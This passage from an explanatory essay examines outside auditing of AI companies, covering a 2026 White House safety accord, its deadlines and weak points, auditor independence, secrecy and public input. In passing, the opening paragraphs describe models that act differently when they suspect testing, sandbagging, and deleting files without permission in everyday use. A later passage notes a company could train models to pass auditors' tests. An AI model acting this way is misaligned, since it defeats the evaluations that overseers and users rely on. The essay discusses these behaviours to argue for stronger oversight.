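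When a model suspects it is being tested, a bad result loses much less of its value than a good one, because the model has still misbehaved. Announcements that a model "passed its safety tests", which companies are keenest to make, therefore need the most careful reading.

Inside access helps with this, up to a point. At Level 2, auditors would use their access to the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging. They could also compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its everyday work for the company's staff. If it never deletes a file without permission in tests but does so once a week in real use, the test results are a poor guide. Outsiders who have only the finished product and the system card cannot make that comparison.

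### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement in which the companies promised to bring in outside auditors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

The accord has four layers:

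1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

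On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The list includes SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place |
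| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

So the companies are due to hire auditors at least a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. That could work well if the auditors help expose gaps in the draft standards. It could also leave them checking a company against its own rules, which is already a weakness of SB 53. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

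The accord also leaves the scope open, so a three-week look at one product and a year-long examination of a whole company could both count as an outside assessment. Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm would have such a conflict, for instance, if it audited safety controls it had helped a company design.

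Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, and would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also asks for rules, and openly argues that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals. The tech auditor who wrote it might benefit too. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and the gap Desai describes is real. But strict entry rules that favoured firms with long experience of security certificates could shut out small research groups that know much more about how AI models misbehave. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation under standards approved by the government, and it would have to settle how strict the entry rules should be.

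As things stand, each company seems likely to pick and pay its own auditor. The same arrangement produced many false readings in Gujarat until researchers changed it. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently. In the meantime, they suggest standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. At Level 3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

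The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and nobody has settled whether the public will see them. A board that learns of a problem can order a fix, and that may matter most. But an unpublished report can't help a parent or a business customer decide whether to trust the product.

There is no penalty for breaking the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The agreement may still have some legal force, because a company that told its customers about an audit that never happened could face a consumer protection claim like those several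 states are considering against OpenAI.

OpenAI was the first to act. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the research company Goodfire, and said the agreements fulfilled the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September, which was evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. An evaluator who must ask for each file, rather than opening any file an employee can, has to know in advance what to request, and the company learns what the evaluator is looking for.

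### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things from outsiders. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. A detailed account of how filters catch questions about biological weapons would help people evade those filters. Privacy law protects some training data, and export rules may bar foreign citizens from seeing certain information. If two rivals use the same auditor, each may worry that its methods will reach the other. Each person given access is also someone a spy could bribe or trick.

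Companies in other industries often manage similar risks before a merger by letting a small "clean team" study their secrets in a closed environment and keeping its members away from decisions in which they could misuse what they learned. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers under confidentiality agreements, with penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent the company from watching the auditor's tests, since it could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

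Splitting the work so that each auditor sees only one part of the company helps limit leaks, but it also makes some dangers harder to spot. Dangers often arise from how the parts interact, which is the strongest argument for auditing the whole company. If one auditor checks the test environment and another checks the alerts, neither may notice that staff ignored an alert about the test environment. At least one lead auditor therefore needs to see the whole company.

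The security argument supports keeping the details of a weakness private, at least until the company has fixed it. It is a much weaker reason to hide who did the audit, how long it took, what the auditor asked to see and what the company refused, since none of that would help a thief. An auditor who writes "the company did not let us see the logs for March" tells readers a lot without revealing anything in the logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and sometimes regulators get the full report while the public gets a redacted or summarised one. Where a company withholds evidence without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

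### A say for the people affected

Even a good professional audit might not cover the promises that matter to users. Security staff will probably want auditors to check how well model weights are protected, and investors will probably want them to assess the risk of lawsuits. A parent may want to know whether an alert arrives when a child talks about suicide. Brundage and colleagues include harms such as addiction and self-harm among the risks auditors should cover, but someone has to decide how much of a limited budget goes to each risk.

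Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recommended in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that the people most likely to be harmed by automated systems should take part directly in auditing them. One way to do this is to let the public nominate claims before an audit starts. The auditor would check some of them and publish whether each was confirmed, false or impossible to establish, with the reason. In the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts, Common Sense Media could only guess why none had reached the new accounts it had linked to a parent's account. An auditor with OpenAI's logs could have looked up what happened to each conversation, probably within a day.

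Users would be less helpful in deciding how to test for weapons knowledge or hidden training runs, because a poor choice could waste months or spread dangerous information. An auditor should also be free to examine things that aren't on the public's list. Few people would have nominated OpenAI's hacking tests before July 2026, because few knew they existed.

Deciding who should speak for the users is harder. Most of a village council's few thousand residents can walk to a meeting, but ChatGPT has around a billion users in almost every country. A public call would mostly attract campaigners, researchers and people with a grievance. They may be well informed, but they aren't typical users, and some take money from the companies, as Common Sense Media does from OpenAI. Organisers could draw part of a panel by lot, as courts do with juries, and pay its members for their time. Panel members would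 need some training, but the company shouldn't provide it.

A public hearing on the findings would raise fewer problems of this kind, since anyone could watch it and it would follow the auditor's technical work. The auditor would present the redacted report, and a senior executive would answer questions about each failure and say when the company would fix it. Brundage and colleagues already propose letting companies correct factual errors before publication, and a hearing would also let users reply.

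Companies would object that anything an executive said could be used in a lawsuit, and their lawyers would probably insist on cautious answers. Some questions would also touch on secrets the executive couldn't discuss. But users could at least ask why a promised repair was late, and the next audit could begin with whatever date the executive gave them.
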